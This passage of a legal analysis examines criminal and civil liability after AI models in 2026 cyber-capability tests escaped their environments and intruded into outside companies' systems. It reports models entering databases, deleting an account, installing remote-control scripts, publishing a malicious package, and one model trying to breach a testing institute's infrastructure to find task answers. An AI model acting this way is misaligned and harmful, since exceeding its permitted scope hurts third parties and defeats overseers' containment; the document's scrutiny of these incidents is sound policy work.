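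The division of work between vendor and developer makes intent even harder to prove. Suppose Irregular's staff knew the internet was available and Anthropic's staff did not. Anthropic would then not have intended to send its model onto the internet, and Irregular might say that it expected Anthropic's instructions to keep the model within scope. A prosecutor would need to show that a particular defendant had the required intent or that the companies were acting together, because the prosecutor cannot simply add one company's knowledge to the other's conduct.

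A vendor's deliberate ignorance might help establish its liability. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that courts can treat defendants as knowing a fact if they consciously avoided confirming it. A vendor may be wilfully blind if it decides not to test its network because it suspects what it would find, whereas forgetting to test is only careless. Even then, wilful blindness establishes only knowledge, and the offences in question require intentional access.

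California's computer-crime statute is broader in one way, since it covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, but only if they do so knowingly and without permission. Alston & Bird mention a recent California law that generally prevents defendants from avoiding civil liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously. The claimant must still prove knowledge where the offence requires it.

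### Three ways to leave a network open

The outcome depends heavily on why the model had internet access. If the vendor left that access on by mistake and believed it was off, a CFAA case should fail for lack of intent, however serious the damage. The outsider would have to rely on negligence or another ground.

The case is harder to decide if the vendor knew that access was open. A vendor can know that a model can reach the internet without intending it to enter a stranger's database. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately provided internet access in its July test but named the networks that models could attack, which is good evidence that it wanted them to stay out of others. Alston & Bird suggest that when a user gives broad instructions to an agent with known hacking abilities, courts may ask whether unauthorised access was foreseeable enough to satisfy the mental-state requirement.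 Foreseeability could be evidence of intent, but treating it as a substitute for intent would turn the offence into one of carelessness.

The design of the task could supply the missing evidence of intent. Anthropic acknowledges that whoever designed the malicious-package exercise may have meant the model to publish the package. If the designer had also known the network was open, they would have intended the model to put malicious code where strangers could run it, which is uncomfortably close to what Morris did.

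A warning strengthens the case further. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case that Smith discusses, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to cause messages to go out on Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The letter mattered because it ended any permission the company might have thought it had. An outsider in a model test never gave permission, so a warning would mainly be evidence of what the vendor knew when it started the next run.

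How much a warning proves about a vendor's intent depends on what it covers. At Irregular's upper limit of one incident in 10,000 simulations, a vendor would need about 46,000 more independent runs before another incident became 99 per cent likely, so a general warning would leave an intrusion on the next run far from certain. But if someone warns the vendor that a particular exercise leads models to a particular company's website, and the vendor repeats that exercise with the network still open, a jury could reasonably infer that the vendor accepted the intrusion as part of the test, and perhaps intended it.

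The public evidence mostly suggests that Irregular left its network open by mistake, and nobody has published evidence of an earlier warning. A claimant would still want to see the pre-July emails and setup instructions before choosing which law to sue under.

### The outsider's claim for damages

Under section 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" can sue the violator. Cohen and colleagues think this could allow claims based on recklessness or foreseeability, but the claimant still has to prove a violation, including intentional access.

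The claimant must also show one of five factors, most likely a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. An outside forensic investigation could easily cost more than $5,000. In Amazon's case the trial judge accepted the hours employees spent detecting and blocking the assistant as a loss, though the appeal court did not rule on this.

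Prosecutors, unlike private claimants, can add together losses from a related series of intrusions and can rely on damage to ten or more computers. The fact that 15 systems ran Claude's package might therefore help a prosecutor without helping any of the systems' owners. A private claimant relying only on the $5,000 factor can recover only economic damages. Private claimants must sue within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage, which could matter to the victim of the January intrusion, which nobody noticed until August.

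Section 1030(g) also rules out any action under it for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A test environment consists largely of software, so a vendor would raise this exclusion. It seems to fit some of the mistakes better than others. Choosing a fictional company name that matches a real domain is arguably negligent design of the task, and Anthropic's decision to leave out certain training exercises is arguably negligent design of the model. Failing to switch on the isolation controls looks more like negligent operation. The vendor could reply that its network settings are part of the software it designed, but the exclusion does not mention configuration or use.

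A court may never need to decide this, because a claim alleging only negligence would already fail for lack of intentional access. The exclusion suggests that Congress did not want the Act to become a general remedy for faulty software. But it applies only to claims under section 1030(g), so it does not prevent an outsider from suing for negligence under state law.

### UK law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar result. A person commits the section 1 offence only if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, and know at that time that the access is unauthorised. A vendor that starts a run against machines it believes are its own lacks that knowledge. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about OpenAI's test, and identifies a possible gap in the Act where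 somebody negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause real harm.

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 uses "reckless" in a way that resembles the US offence. A person can be reckless about impairing a computer but must know that the act itself is unauthorised. The Act creates no equivalent of the US claim for damages, so a British outsider would have to seek compensation under other law.

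### Enforcement so far

President Trump had made AI-assisted hacking an enforcement priority before any of the 2026 intrusions became public. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases under the CFAA and related statutes in which someone has used AI to break into or damage a computer. The order cannot change the elements of an offence, and it creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court. Cohen and colleagues say that companies may now face exposure that did not exist a few months earlier, but this is true only in the sense that prosecutors may look harder for cases.

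The same lawyers advise companies to document their decisions to reduce safeguards, since a written risk analysis can help rebut an accusation of recklessness. The advice is sensible, but these records could also prove that the company knew its network was open.

No criminal charge against Irregular or criminal investigation of it appears to be public, although investigators often don't announce their work. Public attention has focused on the developers. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that nobody had filed criminal charges over OpenAI's intrusions, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. The state filed a civil suit against OpenAI in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Legal experts told the Associated Press that any criminal case would face an extremely high burden, according to *Autonomous AI hacks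 raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), likewise describes a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely, and adds that the lack of real damage helps the companies. He wrote this before Anthropic disclosed that its model had deleted a user's account. Section 1030(a)(2) doesn't require damage, though damage may well influence which cases prosecutors choose. TechCrunch, which he quotes, suggested that the Justice Department might be keener to prosecute if the models had attacked critical infrastructure or come from a Chinese company.

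Congress could remove much of the difficulty over intent. Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Much of the bill's effect on vendors would depend on whether "operator" meant the company that supplies the model, the company that hosts it during a test, or both.

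## Negligence toward people outside the test

A company that cannot prove anyone meant to enter its systems can still sue for negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case similar to the 2026 intrusions, in which a developer's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. According to the paper, the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. The claim is harder to make when a vendor, rather than the developer, hosted the test and the model mostly read and copied data instead of causing extensive property damage.

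Against a vendor, the outsider's claim has five premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Duty: the vendor owed the outsider a duty to take reasonable care.
2. Breach: the vendor took less care than a reasonable vendor would have taken.
3. Factual cause: without that failure, the intrusion would not have happened.
4. Legal cause: the intrusion was a foreseeable enough result for the vendor to answer for it.
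5. Damage: the outsider suffered a loss of a kind that negligence law compensates.

Breach looks like the easiest of these elements to prove, based on the public evidence about Irregular. The outsider's main problem is that many courts recognise no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, and most of the known losses look financial.

### Duty and the rule on financial loss

Tort law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The vendor supplied the machines and a task that consisted of breaking into computers, so the danger came from its own activity. It therefore cannot rely on the principle that the law rarely obliges anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's attack.

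The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) arose from a leak at an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles that lasted almost four months and drove thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims because they had suffered no injury or property damage and had no special relationship with the company. The court was concerned about where liability would end, since when a shop loses customers, its suppliers lose business too.

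A court can, however, award damages for financial loss that follows from damage to the claimant's own property. An outsider therefore needs to show that the model damaged property the outsider owned.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical case that closely resembles the 2026 intrusions. A model repeatedly enters a company's online database. It destroys no data and does no tangible harm, but the company spends a lot of money working out what happened and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently gives the company no remedy, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court found no trespass because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers.

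The losses from the 2026 intrusions differ a good deal in how well they fit the rule:

| Loss | Example | Prospects in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered data | Claude deleted a user account; Muse Spark 1.1 changed a website's database | The best chance, if the court treats data as property |
| A site that stops working | One site's backend stopped responding during a run | Good, if the owner can show that the model caused it |
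| Cleaning a machine | Claude installed a script for remote control | Arguable, because the model altered the machine |
| Investigating copied or exposed data | Claude downloaded users' email addresses | Poor, as in Ramakrishnan's example |
| Income lost by other businesses that rely on the site | None reported | Very poor, as in the gas leak |

Whether data counts as property is uncertain, and courts in two insurance cases reached different conclusions. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers had lost their programming had suffered physical damage, but in 2003 the Fourth Circuit held that data and software are not tangible property. Neither court was deciding a negligence claim, but a judge in an intrusion case would probably face the same arguments.

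An outsider whose data a model copied by accident could easily be unable to recover the cost of responding to the intrusion. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly covers that cost, but only if somebody intended the access, and negligence law, which doesn't require intent, may not cover it.

The outsider could try to distinguish the gas leak case. The court there had no natural way to limit who could recover, and it refused to draw a line five miles from the leak. An intrusion has a more obvious boundary, since the court could limit recovery to the owners of the systems that the model entered. This seems a good argument, because those owners suffered the intrusion directly, whereas the shops were harmed only because their customers stayed away. But a court would still have to depart from the usual requirement of property damage.

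Ramakrishnan would have courts go further and recognise a new duty for developers to take care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them. In the database example, a court would use the federal hacking statute to define the duty. The developer would then be liable for carelessly releasing a model that hacks, even if the developer never intended the hacking.

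Some of the reasons for this proposal apply only to developers. Several of them have promised governments that they would guard against such behaviour, and the developer, not the vendor, made the agent that misbehaved. However, Ramakrishnan also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), which helps an outsider suing a vendor. New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded a third party, although the loss was purely financial, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. A vendor running a hacking test knows more than that, because it knows that the model will try to break into a computer and is uncertain only about whose.

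Ramakrishnan suggests narrower duties for other companies in the supply chain, perhaps limited to gross negligence, and wonders whether nonprofit safety testers should be immune altogether. His example of a culpable testing firm is one that badly fails to check whether a model commits fraud. The case for leniency is much stronger when a tester misses a danger that somebody else created than when a model gets into a stranger's database through the tester's own network. Complete immunity for nonprofits would leave that stranger to bear the loss or seek compensation from the developer.

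English courts limit claims for financial loss in a similar way to California's. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but not for the profit on melts it could not start while the power was off. French law has no general bar on claims for financial loss. Because EU rules usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, victims of the same test in different countries could have quite different claims.

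### Breach and the price of a precaution

The best-known approach to breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew mishandled its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was aboard to call for help. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

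Under Hand's test, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). Hand concluded that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours.

Anthropic's July figures give a rough value for P. Anthropic found six intruding runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a programme of 10,000 runs has a roughly 35 per cent chance of at least one intrusion (1 − (1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Irregular says a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations, so a vendor could reach 10,000 within a few jobs.

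Suppose an engineer spends a day trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment, at a cost of $2,000, and an intrusion costs its victim $200,000. Both dollar figures are illustrative. The expected loss is 0.35 × $200,000, or $70,000. If the check catches only half of the faults, it still reduces the expected loss by $35,000, more than 17 times its cost. On these figures, a vendor that skips the check is plainly careless.

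The same method also shows which precautions a vendor need not take. If runs last 20 hours on average and one person, paid $60 an hour, can watch 20 at once, watching all 10,000 runs would cost $600,000 and prevent at most $70,000 of expected loss. Software that raises an alarm when a test machine contacts an outside address would be far cheaper, so a vendor would find it harder to justify not having it.

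The 35 per cent figure does not deserve much weight, partly because the formula treats the runs as independent, but four of the six intruding runs reached the same company in the same exercise. Runs in the same exercise may be dangerous or safe together, depending on whether the exercise has a fault. Counting the three exercises instead of the six runs gives a chance of about 19 per cent.

The denominator also combines runs on closed networks with runs on open ones, because Anthropic searched all 141,006 runs to find those that had reached the internet. The rate for a model on an open network must be higher, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. The count of six excludes the January intrusion, which the first search missed. It is also so small that, even if the runs were independent, the true rate could reasonably give anything from about 14 to 60 per cent.

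The $2,000 check can be worth its cost despite this uncertainty. Even at a probability of 14 per cent, the expected loss is $28,000. A perfect check would be worth the money unless the probability was below 1 per cent.

A vendor could more plausibly object that P should reflect what it knew at the time. The earliest known intrusion happened in January 2026, and nobody discovered any of the intrusions until July. Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects courts to make claimants prove negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which he considers a high bar while AI safety norms are still emerging. That may well be true of questions such as how a prompt should describe the permitted targets. But checking that a closed network is closed is routine in computer security, and a vendor didn't need data on model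 behaviour to know that it should do this before a hacking test.

The agreement between the vendor and its customers matters more. If Irregular reasonably believed that its customers wanted internet access and would tell their models which systems to leave alone, leaving the network open was not obviously careless, but failing to confirm who was setting the limits would be. If everyone wanted a closed network, the failure is much simpler. Irregular's chief executive said that nobody had configured the isolation controls, which suggests the simpler failure.

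Irregular's same-day fix suggests that the precaution would have taken little effort, but US courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. The claimant could use the fix to show that the precaution was feasible, but only if Irregular disputed that.

### Proving carelessness without the vendor's records

An outsider knows little beyond what happened on its own server. The vendor and its customers hold the network settings, the task and the transcripts. A claimant can demand these records once the case is under way, but it has to decide whether to sue before seeing them, and then find an expert who can explain them to a jury.

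The expert may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing organisations, and that these organisations depend on the developers for access to models. They could lose that access if they testified against a developer. In a claim against a vendor, many of the best-qualified witnesses would be its competitors or customers, who have a stake in the outcome.

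Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from product liability. A claimant normally has to produce some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let the jury decide the case. Under his proposal, proof that the model clearly malfunctioned would be enough. The jury could then find for the claimant without further evidence, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the defendant would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

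He offers two tests for a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model behaved much like a human agent and did something that would have been seriously unlawful and injurious if a human had done it. Or it could ask whether the model violated a clear safety expectation of its user or third parties. Breaking into a real company's database should satisfy either test.

The proposal works better against the developer than against the vendor. A model's bad conduct suggests a fault in how it was trained or tested, but it is weak evidence of how the vendor configured a network. The fact that the model escaped is more useful against the vendor.

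An existing doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court could infer fault without examining the software. The situation seems similar when a hacking model leaves a supposedly closed network through an open connection. The inference is weaker when a model escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face.

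### Other people's part in the harm

Anthropic has said that none of its incidents would have happened on a properly closed network, which is strong evidence of factual cause. Irregular could reply that a better prompt would also have prevented some of them, since a firm prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 from touching the real company's site in every replay. But an event can have several necessary causes, and the outsider has to show only that the vendor's carelessness was one of them.

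The company that several developers' models attacked may be unable to prove which model did what, which could defeat a claim against any one developer. California courts have sometimes helped claimants in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show who had fired it, so the court held both liable unless one could clear himself.

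A claim against the shared vendor largely avoids this difficulty. If all the models that could have deleted a record came from Irregular's environment, it doesn't matter which one did it. Irregular could still blame someone unconnected with the tests, since a website with a basic security weakness may have had other intruders. The victim would need server logs to rule them out.

Legal cause is more open to argument. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts tend to treat a third party's misuse of a product as an intervening cause, which ends the defendant's liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. A vendor could similarly argue that the model's behaviour, the developer's instructions or the outsider's own security was an intervening cause.

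KQED's report on the attack on Hugging Face stresses that OpenAI's models had instructions to hack but not to break into another company's servers. The same is broadly true of the models in Irregular's tests. But the question in negligence is whether a reasonable vendor would have foreseen this kind of harm, even if it would not have foreseen the exact route. Isolating a hacking test is meant to prevent intrusion into other people's computers, so a vendor that built such controls would struggle to call that harm unforeseeable.

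Some details are odder, such as Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package on a public registry, but even there the exercise contained instructions to install a package of that name. Jorge Monroy, a litigation consultant, also warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. This would favour the outsider, but it comes close to judging by hindsight, because almost any accident looks foreseeable afterwards.

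Irregular has a better argument based on Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, which made it easier for Claude to treat a real website as part of the exercise. But the statement was wrong because the network was open, and if Irregular knew that and Anthropic did not, only Irregular could have corrected the mistake. The January incident is more favourable to Irregular because Claude repeatedly tried to abandon the task and a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. A court would probably treat that fault as a second cause alongside the open network and hold both companies responsible.

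In most states, the outsider's weak passwords are unlikely to defeat its claim, though they may reduce its award to reflect its share of the fault. A few states still bar a careless claimant completely. Hand's comparison is useful here too, because in *Carroll Towing* he applied it to the party whose barge had sunk. Setting a strong password takes almost no effort, so a company that left an obvious one on a live database has a poor excuse.

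### California's law on autonomous AI

California has removed one of these arguments by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Irregular did not develop Claude, but a company that runs a model on its own tasks is almost certainly using it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, before any of the known intrusions.

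Under AB 316, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Irregular could not escape liability just by arguing that Claude chose to attack the wrong company, but it could argue that no reasonable vendor would have expected Claude to do so. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, so judges will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is really an argument about autonomy. The claimant must still prove carelessness, and AB 316 does not change the rule on financial loss.

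It applies only if California law governs the claim. All four developers are headquartered in California, but Irregular is an Israeli company and its victims could be anywhere, so which law governs may be one of the first things the parties dispute.

### Whether the loss is worth suing over

The outsider must also prove an actual loss and its amount. The security firms that ran Claude's malicious package may have very little to claim, because they apparently installed it only to inspect it. The firm whose database Claude then entered has a better case. Google denies that its model's intrusions caused any damage, and a victim would have to rebut that with repair bills or evidence of lost data.

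The victims' customers have weaker negligence claims than the victims do. Claude downloaded some users' email addresses and collected chat histories, which could distress the people affected. But Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law compensates emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, such as seeing a close relative killed. A user would probably need to show a more concrete loss.

Legal costs may deter even a company with a good claim. Each side in US litigation normally pays its own lawyers, so a victim with $200,000 of losses could spend more than that proving them. Irregular and its customers also have good reason to settle quietly, since a trial would expose their records. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable tort claims settle before judgment, which is one reason tort law develops slowly. The first victims may therefore receive settlements before any court decides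 what a vendor owes to people outside its tests.

### The cases against developers

The closest case so far is California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than negligence. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the community. The attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A person outside the test who wanted compensation would need to bring a different claim.

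The allegations nevertheless closely resemble a negligence claim. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", deliberately left out protections found in its public models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court accepts this account, later claimants will have a useful precedent on what a company testing hacking models should foresee.

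OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That statement might help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But it also makes it harder for OpenAI, and for any vendor that works with these labs, to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

The analogy with Irregular is imperfect. OpenAI ran its own test and, according to the state, had warning signs, while no earlier warning to Irregular has been made public. On the other hand, OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier first.

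Other suits also target developers. A public interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Four other nonprofits seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names no evaluation vendor as a defendant. Florida pleads negligence and gross negligence against OpenAI, but its case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and their victims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

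The claimants in these cases are states and nonprofits, rather than companies seeking the cost of repairing a database. California's case could still help such a company. OpenAI was a customer of Irregular, and the state is already demanding records of other incidents in which OpenAI's models attacked third parties. Those records might include setup instructions showing whether anyone asked Irregular for a closed network.

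## Liability without proof of fault

In a negligence case, the outsider has to prove that the vendor was careless, usually from records that the vendor holds. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant still has to prove that the defendant caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Liability without proof of fault would help the victims of the Irregular tests only a little, because leaving a supposedly closed network open looks careless anyway. It would help much more if a model escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. US law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and for defective products, but neither category fits a model test well.

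### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even if it works carefully. The modern rule is in section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law that state courts often follow but don't have to. It makes a defendant strictly liable for physical harm that results from an abnormally dangerous activity. According to the text reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, an activity counts as abnormally dangerous if it is not "of common usage" and if its foreseeable risk of causing physical harm stays "highly significant" even if "all actors" take reasonable care.

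Model testing probably meets the condition that the activity not be in common usage, because very few organisations run frontier models against realistic targets with the misuse filters removed. A vendor could argue that hacking tests are common, since security firms attack their clients' computers with permission every day, but a court would probably consider the narrower activity.

The physical harm requirement is a much bigger obstacle. It covers injury to people and damage to tangible property, which excludes most of the known losses from 2026. A claimant could argue that the risk is physical because a model able to enter a company's database could also enter a hospital's systems. Even if a court agreed, the claimant would still have lost only some data. The law professor Keith Porcaro admits this difficulty in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), but thinks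 courts could stretch the rule, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects.

### Whether the danger survives reasonable care

In January 1979, a railway tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the railway that ran the yard had to spend nearly $1 million on the clean-up. The railway sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the Seventh Circuit refused to impose strict liability because the leak came from somebody's carelessness with the car, not from the nature of the chemical, and negligence law could deal with carelessness.

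The Irregular incidents look very similar, since a properly closed network would apparently have prevented them. Section 20 does not apply if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. Courts have applied this rule strictly, even to hazardous substances. The Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions cite the acrylonitrile case alongside a decision that manufacturing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, was not abnormally dangerous.

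The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a better case for strict liability, because the models escaped through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw was not reasonably evident. In that case nobody would have been careless, and Hugging Face would have no negligence claim. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents.

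However, OpenAI could perhaps have copied the necessary software into the environment beforehand and disconnected the service. If a reasonable tester would have done so, the case is about negligence after all. The words "all actors" also appear to include potential victims, such as one company that Gemini entered by guessing passwords. Better passwords might have kept Gemini out.

Section 20 also requires that the risk remaining when everyone is careful be "highly significant". The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits refers to reports that developers were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. That number is limited evidence of the remaining risk because it doesn't separate careful tests from careless ones.

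This condition will become easier to meet as models improve. A test environment is a computer system, and the test measures how well a model breaks into computer systems. Until the test is over, the vendor cannot be sure its own software barriers are strong enough. Porcaro mentions a model that tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's test infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task. The case for applying section 20 is therefore stronger for hacking tests than for AI development generally. Porcaro's main example is the OpenAI escape. The Irregular incidents, which Anthropic disclosed the day after he wrote, support his argument less well.

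English law has a similar rule from the Victorian case *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's reservoir escaped through disused mine shafts into a neighbour's mine. The mill owner did not know that the shafts led there, but still had to pay. The hidden shafts are a good analogy for an unknown flaw in a test network. But according to UK Human Rights Blog, courts have since confined the rule to isolated escapes from land and require the type of harm to be foreseeable, though not the way it came about. The blog says judges are unlikely to create a new strict liability for AI, since most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim. It also suggests trespass to goods, under which the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable in 2026 for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. That infection was deliberate, though, and no court has yet applied the tort to an accidental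 intrusion into a database.

### Whether the law should change

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, and that strict liability would make them pay. He also thinks strict liability is easier to apply than negligence, because a court need not decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. And it rewards a company for inventing new precautions, whereas negligence law mostly requires established ones.

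Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates the gap in negligence law with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would ask whether a vendor had checked its network, but probably not whether it needed to do 10,000 runs with the filters off when 2,000 would have been enough. A vendor that had to pay for every intrusion, regardless of fault, would have a reason to consider whether it needed the extra runs.

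Weil also wants punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion. Divided among the victims, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages. He concedes that current law generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

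Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. His prediction fits the Restatement (Second), which many states still use and which lists value to the community among the factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The Restatement (Third) dropped that factor. Calo is probably still right, because physical harm is still required and, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

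Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability on policy grounds. A developer does not receive all the benefits of its model, so making it pay for all the harm could lead it to withhold useful abilities. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, and that liability would slow developers down only when the expected harm approached the expected benefit.

Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger for testing than for development. Much of the value of a dangerous-capability test goes to people who might otherwise suffer from the model's release, and they pay the vendor nothing. Subsidies could fix this in principle, but if strict liability took effect without them, the vendor would bear the full cost of its accidents and receive only a small part of the value of its work.

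### Whether small vendors could survive it

The average cost of strict liability might be modest. In the earlier Hand comparison, which used illustrative figures, a programme of 10,000 runs has an expected loss of $70,000, which a cheap network check reduces to $35,000. Under negligence law, outsiders bear the remaining $35,000 if the vendor has been careful. Strict liability would move that cost to the vendor, which could recover it by charging $3.50 more per run. Developers could easily afford this, and the price would reflect the risk, as Weil wants.

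A single very large loss is much harder to absorb. Suppose the same programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing a worm that does $1 billion of damage. This adds an average of only $1 per run, but the judgment would be more than twice Irregular's 2025 valuation of $450 million. The $2 billion in punitive damages in Weil's example would be more than four times that valuation. If it could not find insurance, a careful vendor with 35 employees might reasonably choose another line of business.

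Bankruptcy also weakens the argument that strict liability makes vendors take the full cost of accidents into account. A company cannot lose more than it has, so a vendor with few assets has little financial reason to prevent the largest accidents. Strict liability could therefore drive cautious vendors out of the market while doing little to restrain reckless ones.

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, who fears that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The effect on test vendors would depend on their funding. METR is funded mainly by donations, so it cannot recover the cost of liability by raising prices. US government testers would be largely exempt, since the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow strict liability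 claims against the government. Large developers can afford the damages and could take more testing in-house, which would leave the public with less independent evidence about their models.

However, strict liability has one advantage for safety research. Under negligence law, a company that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that this discourages investigation. Such evidence matters less if the company has to pay regardless of fault, though this helps only if the testing continues.

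One compromise is to cap liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the US nuclear industry must pay for an accident. They think a similar cap could encourage AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily, but acknowledge that it would not reduce the underlying danger. Weil opposes this model for frontier AI because, unlike with nuclear plants, nobody knows which rules would make the technology safe. That objection is weaker for a cap that covers vendors hosting tests, because engineers know how to disconnect a network.

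Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms call for different rules, including negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation. That approach suits model testing because negligence can deal with a network that somebody forgot to close, while a statute could impose strict liability for escapes that careful testers cannot prevent and cap that liability for small vendors. The statute could also expressly cover lost data, which judges would struggle to do under section 20.

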